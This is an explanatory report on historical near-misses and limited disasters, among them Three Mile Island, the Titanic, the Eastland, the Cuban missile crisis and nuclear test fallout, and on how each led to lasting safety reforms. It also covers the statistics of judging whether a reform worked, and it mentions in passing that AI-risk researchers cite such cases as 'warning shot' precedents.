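# Near-misses and limited disasters that led to effective safety reform

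## What counts as a warning that led to effective reform

Many safety rules in dangerous industries followed an accident or a near-miss, but plenty of accidents and near-misses change nothing. Two similar valve failures show the difference. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio that was running at low power. No serious harm followed, and neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants how their operators should respond to such a failure. On March 28, 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators in Ohio had done, but this time the reactor core suffered severe damage. The report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) traces both sequences. The accident transformed American nuclear power, and J. Samuel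 Walker's history *Three Mile Island* ranks it as the most important event in the country's half-century of nuclear regulation.

Three Mile Island is one of eight episodes in which a warning led to reform. The others are the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 together with the fallout from nuclear tests, a series of aviation accidents, the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, deaths under anesthesia, the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite several of these as precedents because they want to know whether an early AI accident would lead to protective rules in time.

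### Terms

A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late correction. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives Fukushima Daini as an example. The earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 also flooded the neighboring Daini plant, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and skilled operators kept the reactors under control.

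A *limited disaster* is an event that does real harm, but far less than the same hazard could do at its worst. Whether an event is a limited disaster or a near-miss depends on what counts as harm. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an entry in a database of lessons for chemical engineers, classifies Three Mile Island as a near-miss, with no deaths, no injuries and a cost of $973 million. Ruining a reactor at that cost is real harm, so the accident is classified here as a limited disaster.

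A *precursor* is an earlier, smaller event with the same cause as a later accident, as Davis-Besse was for Three Mile Island. By this definition, nobody can be sure an event is a precursor until the accident happens. Nuclear engineers use the word more broadly, for any event in which the core survived but would not have if something else had also gone wrong, whether or not an accident follows. The broader meaning matters below because statisticians can count these events.

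In the debate about AI, a *warning shot* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger, but the term is used loosely. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a survey of such events by a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes one definition under which only a global catastrophe qualifies. It also lists a rival term, "fire alarm", for an event, whether or not it does harm, after which everyone knows that action is due and that everyone else knows it too.

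There is some reason to separate the harm an event caused from the public's reaction to it. The same AI Impacts survey lists Dolly, the sheep that Scottish scientists cloned in the 1990s, among the events that preceded a steep rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops. Dolly hurt nobody and had little to do with those crops. A strong public reaction is therefore poor evidence that an event revealed a large danger, or that the later rules addressed it.

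### Four tests

A reform counts as effective here if it passes four tests:

- Somebody with the authority to do so adopted it.
- The people it applied to carried it out.
- Harm then fell, at least partly because of the reform.
- It stayed in force.

Reforms can fail at any of these points. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's operating company, Metropolitan Edison, adopted a quality assurance plan that met the regulator's requirements but did not implement it adequately. The President's Commission found that the company had too few inspectors to do the inspections in the plan. The company was also supposed to review all plant procedures every two years, but it had reviewed none of the reactor's procedures that were more than two years old.

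The indicator light is a stranger case. The relief valve on the same reactor had already stuck open once, about a year before the accident, and the plant's staff then added a light for it in the control room. The light showed only that a signal had been sent telling the valve to close, but the operators thought it showed the valve's actual position. On March 28 they relied on it and believed the valve had closed, while the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. The staff had made this reform in response to a warning, and it helped to confuse the operators when the valve stuck again.

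Deciding whether a reform lasted takes judgment as well as dates. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and later began to restart them. By the end of 2024, 14 were operating and 19 remained in suspension, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual count, *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). One could equally see the restarts as a weakening of the response or as the proper end of a temporary precaution. Permanent rules and institutions are easier to judge, though a rule can formally remain in place long after inspectors have stopped enforcing it.

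### What would have happened anyway

The third test is the hardest, since harm can fall after a reform without falling because of it. Crediting a warning with saving lives requires a judgment about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would probably have happened without the event or without the reform. The event deserves little credit if the reform was coming anyway, and the reform deserves little if safety improved for other reasons.

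Three Mile Island raises both doubts. AI Impacts says the accident "reinforced already increasing safety regulations". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US government's regulator of civilian nuclear power, had existed since 1975, and utilities had already canceled many planned plants. Early in 1977, managers at the company that owned Three Mile Island recognized that they should make a single organization responsible for operating their plants, and that spring outside auditors recommended clearer lines of responsibility. The idea therefore predated the accident, but the company integrated its management only after the accident in 1979. We cannot tell from the documents whether or when it would have done so otherwise.

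Improvement had many other causes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* credits changes made over more than 45 years, including resident inspectors at every plant, immediate reporting of serious events and an operations center staffed around the clock. In its answers to common questions about risk, the NRC adds that plants changed partly in response to real accidents and partly in response to analyses of hypothetical ones. These analyses began before 1979. In 1974, a major government study of reactor safety found that small leaks of the Three Mile Island type were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated.

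Places that had no accident are of limited use as a control group, because a well-publicized accident leaves few places unaffected. Wheatley and colleagues report that the estimated risk at Beznau, a Swiss plant, also dropped sharply around 1990, after an investment of half a billion dollars in bunkered safety systems. The improvement appears to have come without a disaster at home, but Swiss engineers could read about Three Mile Island, and nobody can observe what Beznau's owners would have spent if that accident had not happened.

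The remaining evidence is mostly circumstantial. It includes how far along the reform was before the event and how fast it was moving, whether the new rule addressed the actual cause of the accident, and whether harm fell when the rule took effect or was already falling at the same pace. Such evidence can make a causal claim more credible but cannot prove it.

### Why rare events make success hard to prove

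When a reform works, the evidence is an absence of accidents. If accidents were already rare before the reform, a long period without one is weaker evidence than it seems.

Surgeons face the same difficulty. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting no deaths, and sometimes no complications, from new keyhole operations. They recommended the *rule of three*, a formula from the statistician Hanley. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

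The derivation is short. If the event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a surgeon has performed 100 operations with no deaths, that record alone rules out only a death rate above roughly 3%.

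For reactors the trials are *reactor-years*, each of which is one reactor operating for one year. The IAEA puts American experience at 4,973 reactor-years up to the end of 2024. The President's Commission counted "more than 400" before Three Mile Island. That leaves roughly 4,500 since the accident, with no further core melt, and the rule of three gives

3 / 4,500 = 1 / 1,500

per reactor-year as the upper limit. The count has grown since, but slowly. The United States had 94 reactors in operation in March 2026, according to the EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry*, a page from the federal Energy Information Administration, so by the autumn of 2026 the total since the accident was near 4,700 and the limit near 1 in 1,600.

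This result is weak because, with 94 reactors running, a rate of 1 in 1,500 would mean a core melt somewhere in the country about every 16 years. The guidelines that Wheatley and colleagues cite for older plants allow no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Demonstrating that rate from the operating record alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt. The world had accumulated only about 20,000 by the end of 2024, and those included several core melts. The current American fleet would need about another 270 years to reach 30,000.

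The comparison with the past is only suggestive evidence that reform worked. There was one accident in the first 400 or so reactor-years, then none in more than ten times as many. If the underlying rate had never changed, a single accident in the 4,973 reactor-years would have had about an 8% chance of falling in the first 400. That misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and it overstates the case for reform, because the accident itself determined where the first period ended.

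The rule of three gives the highest rate that remains plausible, not a best estimate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that such conservative bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and that an analyst should use everything known about the system as well as the count of zero. The rule also treats every trial as alike. The NRC objects to crude accident statistics for this reason, since plants differ in design and have changed over time. The objection has merit, but an analyst trying to establish that a reform changed the plants cannot start by assuming that it did.

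The best way around the shortage of accidents is to count precursors, in the engineers' broader sense. Analysts score each recorded event by estimating the probability that it would have led to core damage. The NRC explains that a score of 0.001 means a 1 in 1,000 chance. Analysts then add up the scores for a period and divide by the number of reactor-years in it. Ten events with that score, in a year with 100 reactors running, would add up to 0.01 expected accidents, or 1 per 10,000 reactor-years.

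Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues find that the risk of core damage in the American fleet fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute the drop to refitted equipment and to lessons from the action plan that the NRC drew up after the accident. This is much better evidence than the absence of meltdowns, though a few events dominate the early totals. In an NRC analysis, a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant makes up 93% of the sum for 1975, and Three Mile Island makes up nearly all of the sum for 1979. Wheatley and colleagues point out that scoring the accident as a certainty overcounts it, because the valve might have closed. That inflates the starting point and exaggerates the fall. The scores also depend on models of how plants fail, and the NRC's models had missed 30% of the significant precursors between 2000 and 2010. Safety most likely still improved a great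 deal, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement to credit to any one reform.

It is easier to judge whether a reform worked where deaths were once common, as in some branches of medicine, because analysts can compare death rates directly. It is hardest for nuclear war. If each year since 1963 counts as a separate trial, 63 years without a nuclear war rule out only annual probabilities above about 5%.

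### Why these eight cases

All eight cases are on the list because reform followed, so they can show how a warning led to rules and institutions, but not how often this happens. This selection also makes it hard to tell why reform followed. If most of the eight involved a visible harm or a cheap remedy, that might explain their success, but the same might be equally true of warnings that came to nothing. The report later includes some failed responses for comparison.

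The stuck valve at Three Mile Island shows how a list of successes can mislead. According to the President's Commission, relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which did not inform its customers. A history that begins with the accident in March 1979 includes one warning and one reform but omits these nine earlier failures, none of which prompted an adequate response. The count includes only recorded failures.

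Chernobyl fits the list least well because it was a full disaster by ordinary standards. About 30 people died within three months, and AI Impacts gives the World Health Organization's estimate of later cancer deaths as about 9,000, though that estimate remains in dispute. The list includes Chernobyl because it was limited compared with what nuclear accidents and nuclear war could do. It is also included because writers often cite the two treaties that followed it, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them, as proof that governments can respond to a catastrophe together.

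## The Titanic and the first international convention on safety at sea

The British liner *Titanic* struck an iceberg on its first voyage to New York on the night of April 14, 1912, and sank early the next morning. About 1,500 of the 2,201 people aboard died. The lifeboats had places for 1,178, which was more than British law required.

### The rule that failed

The Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated British shipping, based its lifeboat requirements on a ship's *gross tonnage*, a measure of internal volume, rather than the number of people aboard. Its table dated from 1894 and ended with a single class for all ships of 10,000 tons or more. The largest emigrant steamer then was the *Lucania*, at 12,952 tons, but the *Titanic*, at 46,328 tons, fell into the same class.

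The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in the chapter *Board of Trade's Administration*, set out the calculation. A ship in the top class needed 16 boats under davits, the small cranes that lower them, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. An emigrant ship also had to carry three-quarters as much again in extra boats or rafts:

5,500 + (3/4 × 5,500) = 9,625 cubic feet

At 10 cubic feet per person, that is room for 962 people. It would have held 44% of those aboard that night and 27% of the 3,547 people the ship could legally carry.

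In 1887, 25 years before the Titanic sank, a House of Commons committee said the law should compel passenger ships to carry enough boats and other equipment to save everyone in moderate weather. The Board of Trade's rules never went that far. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, explained to the inquiry why he had not changed the lifeboat requirements. He said that Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, that newer ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments, that shipping lines had agreed on routes that reduced the risk of meeting ice, and that ships now had wireless. He also thought that a crew could not quickly launch more than about 16 boats, and that owners were already exceeding the minimum.

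Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in this explanation but held that it did not justify the delay. A clean safety record was weak evidence of safety, as it was with nuclear reactors. Chalmers's argument about launching was stronger. Roughly 700 people survived, so more than 400 places in the boats went unused, and extra boats would have saved more people only if the crew had managed to launch and fill them.

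The Board had begun to revise the table before the disaster, after questions in Parliament in 1910 and 1911, and its advisory committee reported in July 1911. According to a speech in Hansard (1912), the official record of Parliament, the committee's proposals would have raised the requirement for the largest ships to 14,300 cubic feet, but the Board had done nothing to carry them out by May 1912. At the same 10 cubic feet per person, the new minimum would have been about 1,430 places, which would have left about a third of the people on the *Titanic* without one. Some reform was therefore coming anyway, but it would not have required lifeboat places for everyone.

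### The Republic and the Californian

An earlier rescue had made the shortage of lifeboats look less dangerous. On January 23, 1909, the liner *Republic* collided with another ship, the *Florida*, in fog off Nantucket, killing six people. *Maritime Radio Distress Call Saves 1,500 Lives*, from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, recounts how the *Republic*'s wireless operator, Jack Binns, called for help, and how small boats then ferried the survivors from both ships to safety. *The Collision, the rescue, and its aftermath*, an account on a website about Binns, argues that the shipping world wrongly concluded that there would always be time to ferry passengers to another ship.

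The rescue probably strengthened this belief but did not create it. Board of Trade officials had already written in 1886 that lifeboats in mid-ocean would be of little use unless help was near. Chalmers cited wireless among his reasons, but the explanation Mersey quoted does not mention the *Republic*.

A plan to ferry passengers to another ship works only if that ship arrives in time. The *Californian* was nearby when the *Titanic* sank, but its only wireless operator had gone off duty and did not hear the distress calls. Its crew could also see distress signals, and the American investigation concluded that the ship had failed to respond to them (The Spectator, 1912).

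### Two inquiries and a change in American law

The U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce reported first, in *"Titanic" Disaster*, after 18 days of hearings and 86 witnesses. The British court held 37 public sittings and examined 97 witnesses, according to its *Annex to the Report*. The Senate committee stressed that the ship had ignored ice warnings, that water could flow over the tops of its supposedly watertight compartments, and that nobody had warned the passengers systematically. The British court's *Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering* (Mersey, 1912) attributed the collision to excessive speed. Hansard records that a speaker in the Commons that October described Mersey's verdict on the outdated rules as "a very grave censure" of the Board of Trade, although the Board had requested the British investigation and written its questions.

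Both inquiries recommended wireless operators on duty day and night, regular boat drills, and lifeboat places for everyone. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* allowed no exceptions on lifeboats, but the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations* let the Board of Trade relax the requirement where it was impracticable. The senators also specified that new ships should stay afloat with any two adjacent compartments flooded, while the British court left hull design to an expert committee. The court also recommended that ships slow down or change course at night when ice was reported ahead, and called for an international conference.

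The senators could put pressure on foreign governments because the United States accepted safety certificates from countries with similar inspection laws. The committee proposed to stop accepting the certificates unless those countries revised their laws soon. Foreign ships would then have had to meet American requirements before carrying passengers from American ports. Shipping companies were already making changes. J. Bruce Ismay, president of the company that controlled the *Titanic*'s owner, told the committee that he had ordered his ships not to sail with more people than their lifeboats could hold.

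Congress passed two laws on wireless within four months of the sinking. One was the Radio Act of 1912. The other, passed on July 23, 1912, amended *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910), which had required ocean steamers carrying 50 or more people to have a wireless set and one skilled operator when they left an American port. The amendment required a backup power supply and at least two operators, with one on duty at all times. It applied to foreign ships too. Cargo steamers could replace the second operator with a crew member who could recognize distress calls. Many accounts, including the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910*, mistakenly credit the rule on operators to the Radio Act.

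*An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912), known as the Radio Act, followed on August 13. It introduced licenses for stations and operators and gave distress calls absolute priority. The Senate had already passed this bill when its committee reported on the *Titanic*, and Congress had considered many others since 1910. Congress would probably have regulated radio before long even without the disaster, though perhaps without requiring ships to keep a continuous radio watch.

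### The convention of 1914

Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913, with Mersey presiding, and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on January 20, 1914. The Spectator (1914) marveled that they had reached almost unanimous agreement on such a technical subject in two months.

The convention's central rule reversed the logic of the British table. No ship could carry more people at any point in its voyage than its lifeboats and approved rafts could hold, as Marine Review (1914) summarized it. According to the National Archives, in *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, the convention also required the larger classes of ship to keep a continuous radio watch, crews to hold drills, and governments to inspect ships every year. It also provided for an international patrol to warn of icebergs.

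The First World War began six months later. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the convention, and Britain reserved the right to postpone enforcing parts of it until the war ended. Official sources disagree about whether it ever became binding. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, an entry in a treaty database, gives July 1, 1915, as the date it came into force. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, states in its *History of life-saving appliances requirements* that the war prevented this. Phillips and Sirkar (2012), in *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*, agree with the IMO and give July 1, 1915, as the intended date, so the database may repeat the date in the treaty. Either way, the convention did not produce the common international standard the delegates had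 agreed on.

### The Eastland

On July 24, 1915, the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in the Chicago River with about 2,500 passengers aboard, and 844 people died. Earlier that month, the owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts to the top deck. Lochbaum argues in *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?* that the *Eastland* very likely would not have capsized if the *Titanic* had not sunk.

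Lochbaum says the owners installed the boats to comply with SOLAS, but the United States had not ratified the convention. A retired Coast Guard captain gives a different explanation in *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen, 2015). In April 1912 federal inspectors began to set lifeboat requirements by passenger numbers, and the *Eastland*'s limit fell to 2,000 passengers for the 1913 season. The Seamen's Act, which Congress passed in March 1915, required still more boats from that November. The owners added the boats before any law required them to, because this let them carry 2,500 passengers in the meantime.

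It is harder to say how much the weight mattered. The boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons. That spring the owners had also laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete on lower decks. Tonnage alone cannot settle which did more damage, because the effect depends on height. Adding w tons at a height h above the center of gravity of a ship weighing W tons raises that center by

w × h / (W + w)

and the higher the center of gravity, the less the ship resists tipping. By this formula, 12 tons placed 24 feet above the center of gravity do about as much harm as 48 tons placed 6 feet above it. The boats also had an indirect effect, since they allowed 500 more passengers aboard than in 1913. At 150 pounds each, those passengers would have weighed about 37 tons, and they could all move to one side.

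On the other hand, the *Eastland* had nearly capsized in July 1904, long before the *Titanic* disaster led to the addition of boats. The builders had shortened the design and added a deck, apparently without recalculating the ship's stability. The ballast tanks, which the crew filled with water to steady the ship, had no gauges, so the engineers estimated the level from how long the pumps had run. Christensen concludes that the design and later alterations made the accident inevitable. Hilton (1995), in *Eastland*, the fullest history of the disaster, puts more weight on the added boats and rafts, according to a review that his publisher quotes.

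"Inevitable" seems too strong for a ship that had survived twelve seasons, some of them with a higher passenger limit. Lochbaum's claim also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody tested the ship's stability after the changes of 1915. The boats, and the additional passengers they allowed the ship to carry, probably helped to tip a ship that had almost no margin of stability left. A stability test might have revealed this, but the federal inspection service had no power to require one.

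In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, a Great Lakes shipping executive, warned a Senate committee that the Seamen's Act would make ships top-heavy and would probably capsize one. His commercial interest in opposing the bill may have made the warning easier to dismiss.

The capsizing also led to reforms. Within two weeks Chicago required stability tests for large passenger steamers. In the first test, inspectors had 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each moved to one side of the *Christopher Columbus*, which leaned 12 degrees and passed. A 1917 law gave senior inspectors control over increases in passenger capacity. The recommendation that naval architects approve ship plans took much longer to become law.

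### The later conventions and tacit acceptance

Governments agreed on a second convention in 1929. The conference updated the 1914 rules on lifeboats and launching gear, according to a contemporary report in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes collection. New versions followed in 1948 and 1960. The 1960 convention extended many rules for passenger ships to cargo ships and provided for liferafts.

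Keeping the rules current then became a problem. Under the older conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted it. As membership grew, so did the number of acceptances required, and a government could block a change by neglecting the paperwork. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to come into force, as the IMO's *Conventions* explains.

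The convention of 1974, in force since 1980, solved this with *tacit acceptance*. Most technical amendments now take effect on a set date unless enough governments object beforehand. The standard period for objections is two years, which the IMO's safety committee can shorten to one. To block an amendment, objections must come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A government that does nothing therefore counts as accepting. Amendments now generally come into force within 18 to 24 months. (The later treaty on the ozone layer lets its members tighten some limits by vote.)

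This procedure addresses the fault in the 1894 table, which stayed the same while ships grew to more than four times the size of its top class. It cannot ensure that anyone follows the rules. The IMO has no enforcement powers, so it depends on the countries where ships are registered and on port inspectors, who can stop an unsafe ship from sailing.

### The ice patrol

The US Coast Guard's International Ice Patrol has tracked icebergs in the North Atlantic since shortly before the First World War. The Coast Guard has long claimed that no ship that heeded the patrol's warnings has lost lives in a collision with an iceberg.

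That is a good record, but it covers only ships that followed the advice, so a ship that entered the danger zone and sank would not count against it. Captains who heed warnings may also be more careful in other ways. Deadly collisions with icebergs were rare even before the patrol existed, which was one of Chalmers's reasons for leaving the lifeboat table unchanged.

Ships also had other ways to avoid ice. The Spectator (1929) noted that the great shipping lines took a more southerly route in summer, when the ice drifted south. Chalmers had described agreed routes of this kind before the patrol began, so the patrol was not solely responsible for them. Radar later helped crews detect icebergs. The patrol was suspended during the First World War, but the war also changed the routes, the traffic and the dangers, so comparing those years with others does not isolate the patrol's effect. The record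 is consistent with the patrol having saved many lives, but it gives no reliable way to estimate how many.

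## The Cuban missile crisis, radioactive fallout and the agreements of 1963

In the summer of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements about nuclear weapons. The hotline agreement of June 20 set up a direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries and Britain signed on August 5, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both agreements took effect within months, unlike the first convention on safety at sea.

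Two warnings preceded the agreements of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a near-miss, and the fallout from nuclear tests was a limited disaster that had been harming people for years.

### Slow letters between Moscow and Washington

In October 1962, American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22 and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on October 28. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

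Khrushchev had opened the way to this settlement in a long letter on October 26. According to the State Department's notes in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), a messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., and the full text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Moscow was seven hours ahead, so the letter took about eleven and a half hours. The embassy dated its telegram 7 p.m., a little over two hours after the messenger arrived, so most of the delay came afterward, while staff encoded, sent, decoded and passed on the text.

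The next morning, before Kennedy had answered Khrushchev's letter of October 26, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with the new demand about Turkey, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess which one represented Soviet policy. Both leaders began to use the news media because official channels were too slow. Kennedy gave his answer of October 27 to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy, according to the heading of *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (Kennedy, 1962). The following day he replied to Khrushchev's broadcast acceptance before he had received the official text, as he acknowledged in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (Kennedy, 1962).

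Broadcasting was fast but unsuitable for a secret concession. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, made the promise about Turkey in person to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of October 27. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* records Kennedy's warning that delay was very risky and that some American generals were "itching for a fight".

### The dangers of October 27

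Several of the most dangerous events of the crisis happened that same day, and neither leader had ordered them. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow, killing the pilot. Another U-2, which had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to look for debris from Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear missiles.

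American warships were also hunting four Soviet diesel submarines. The Americans did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had ordered the Navy to signal the submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that although Washington sent Moscow a description of the procedure, the exhausted crews still feared that the explosions were dangerous.

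Historians disagree about how close one submarine, B-59, came to using its nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, lost his temper during the depth charging and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was traveling on the submarine, calmed him, and they decided to surface. The commanders of the other submarines do not believe Savitsky gave such an order.

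One of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, nonetheless told a similar story in 2012, though he placed it after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, as summarized by the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights on, firing past it. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov realized the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called the captain back. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

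Ketov was not aboard B-59, and Orlov did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he was evasive in his only known public statement, in 1997. He described gunfire and blinding lights, and said that a captain *could* have dived and assumed he was at war. He mentioned nuclear weapons only in reference to a newspaper headline. He was presenting the official version and resented the publicity, so his saying so little about them is weak evidence either way.

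Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo in a moment of panic, but none of these accounts shows a crew about to fire it. Orlov thought an accident with the weapon was a greater danger than a deliberate launch. This testimony supports a weaker conclusion than the strongest version of the story, which appears on a page from George Mason University. In that version, the captain gave an order to load the torpedo and prepare to fire it, and luck was indispensable in preventing a world war.

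The B-59 incident cannot explain the agreements of 1963, because American officials did not know how close the submarine had come to disaster. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the draft report they prepared for their superiors in Moscow, and the story did not become public until 1995.

### The hotline

Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis. The United States included rapid links between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar idea to its own draft in July. Both proposals were part of plans for general disarmament that had little chance of success. In December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis, American negotiators suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately. The official history printed with the agreement in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Memorandum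 of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) describes these steps. The crisis probably helped to separate the idea of a hotline from the larger disarmament plans.

The hotline used teleprinters, machines that send and print text, rather than telephones. A cable linked them from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each country wrote in its own language, so it supplied the other with four sets of its own equipment to receive the messages.

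Messages traveled in code. The encoding machine combined each character with one from a tape of random characters, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to reverse the process. If *m* is a character of the message and *k* the character on the tape, both written as binary digits, then adding *k* twice, without carrying, restores the original:

(m + k) + k = m

Operators used each tape only once, which left no pattern for an eavesdropper to find. The method was already well known, so neither government had to reveal its secret ciphers. Each embassy delivered the tapes for its government's messages by hand.

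The link began working on August 30, 1963. It sent roughly 60 words a minute, so a 3,000-word letter would take 50 minutes to send. The recipient still had to translate it, but the link would have removed most of the delay of October 26.

The American and Soviet governments first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message on June 5. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* three days later, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that American planes were flying toward the ship to investigate. According to the official history, the hotline prevented misunderstandings about the American fleet. But on June 10 Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

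The governments used the hotline again in the war of 1973 and agreed to modernize it in 1971, 1984 and 1988. The Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984) describes adding fax machines, which could send maps and charts. The hotline therefore passes the tests of adoption, use and durability. Its effect on the risk of war is harder to establish, since nobody knows how the crises of 1967 and 1973 would have gone without it.

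The hotline also did not address the main dangers of October 27. The officers who shot down the U-2 did not wait for orders from Moscow, and the captain of B-59 could not reach Moscow. A link between leaders helps only if they control their own forces. McNamara came to doubt the whole idea of crisis management, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history.

### Castle Bravo

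On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The explosion was equivalent to 15 megatons (million tons) of TNT, or about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. Most accounts say that the designers expected about 6 megatons, although *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives 8. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced extra fuel for the explosion.

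The explosion sucked up pulverized coral, which fell back as radioactive ash. A military study found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Ash fell on more than 200 Marshall Islanders, most heavily on Rongelap Atoll, which American ships did not evacuate until about two days later. Many Rongelap residents suffered burns, nausea and hair loss. American officials let them return in 1957, but thyroid tumors began to appear in the 1960s, especially among those who had been children in 1954. The community left the atoll again in 1985 because it feared the remaining contamination.

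The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the zone the United States had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. Burr and Montford say radiation certainly played a role in his death. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons over the following year or so.

The cause of the harm was easy to identify in these cases because people close to a known explosion became ill soon afterward, with symptoms that doctors recognized. Harm from fallout that spread around the world was harder to trace, because the fallout exposed far more people to much smaller doses.

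### Strontium-90 and the baby tooth survey

The most worrying component of this global fallout was strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium with a half-life of about 29 years. It fell on pastures with the rain, cows ate the grass, and some of the strontium passed into their milk. Cows pass on a smaller share of strontium than of calcium, which limited the amount, but growing children drank a great deal of milk and used its calcium to build bone. Because strontium resembles calcium chemically, their bones took up strontium-90 too. There it irradiated the surrounding tissue, including the marrow, where blood cells form.

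The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons program, denied that the tests were harming public health, but Burr and Montford point out that its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Scientists had difficulty measuring children's exposure because the obvious way to measure strontium in bone was to take samples from people who had died.

In 1958 a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis set out to measure how much strontium-90 children had absorbed. They asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, with details such as when and where each child was born and whether the child had been breastfed. The crowns of baby teeth form before birth and during the first year or so of life, and then change little, so a tooth that falls out at age seven preserves a record of the strontium-90 the child absorbed around the time of birth. The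 survey eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Researchers sorted them by birth date and type, and combined many teeth in each sample because one tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure.

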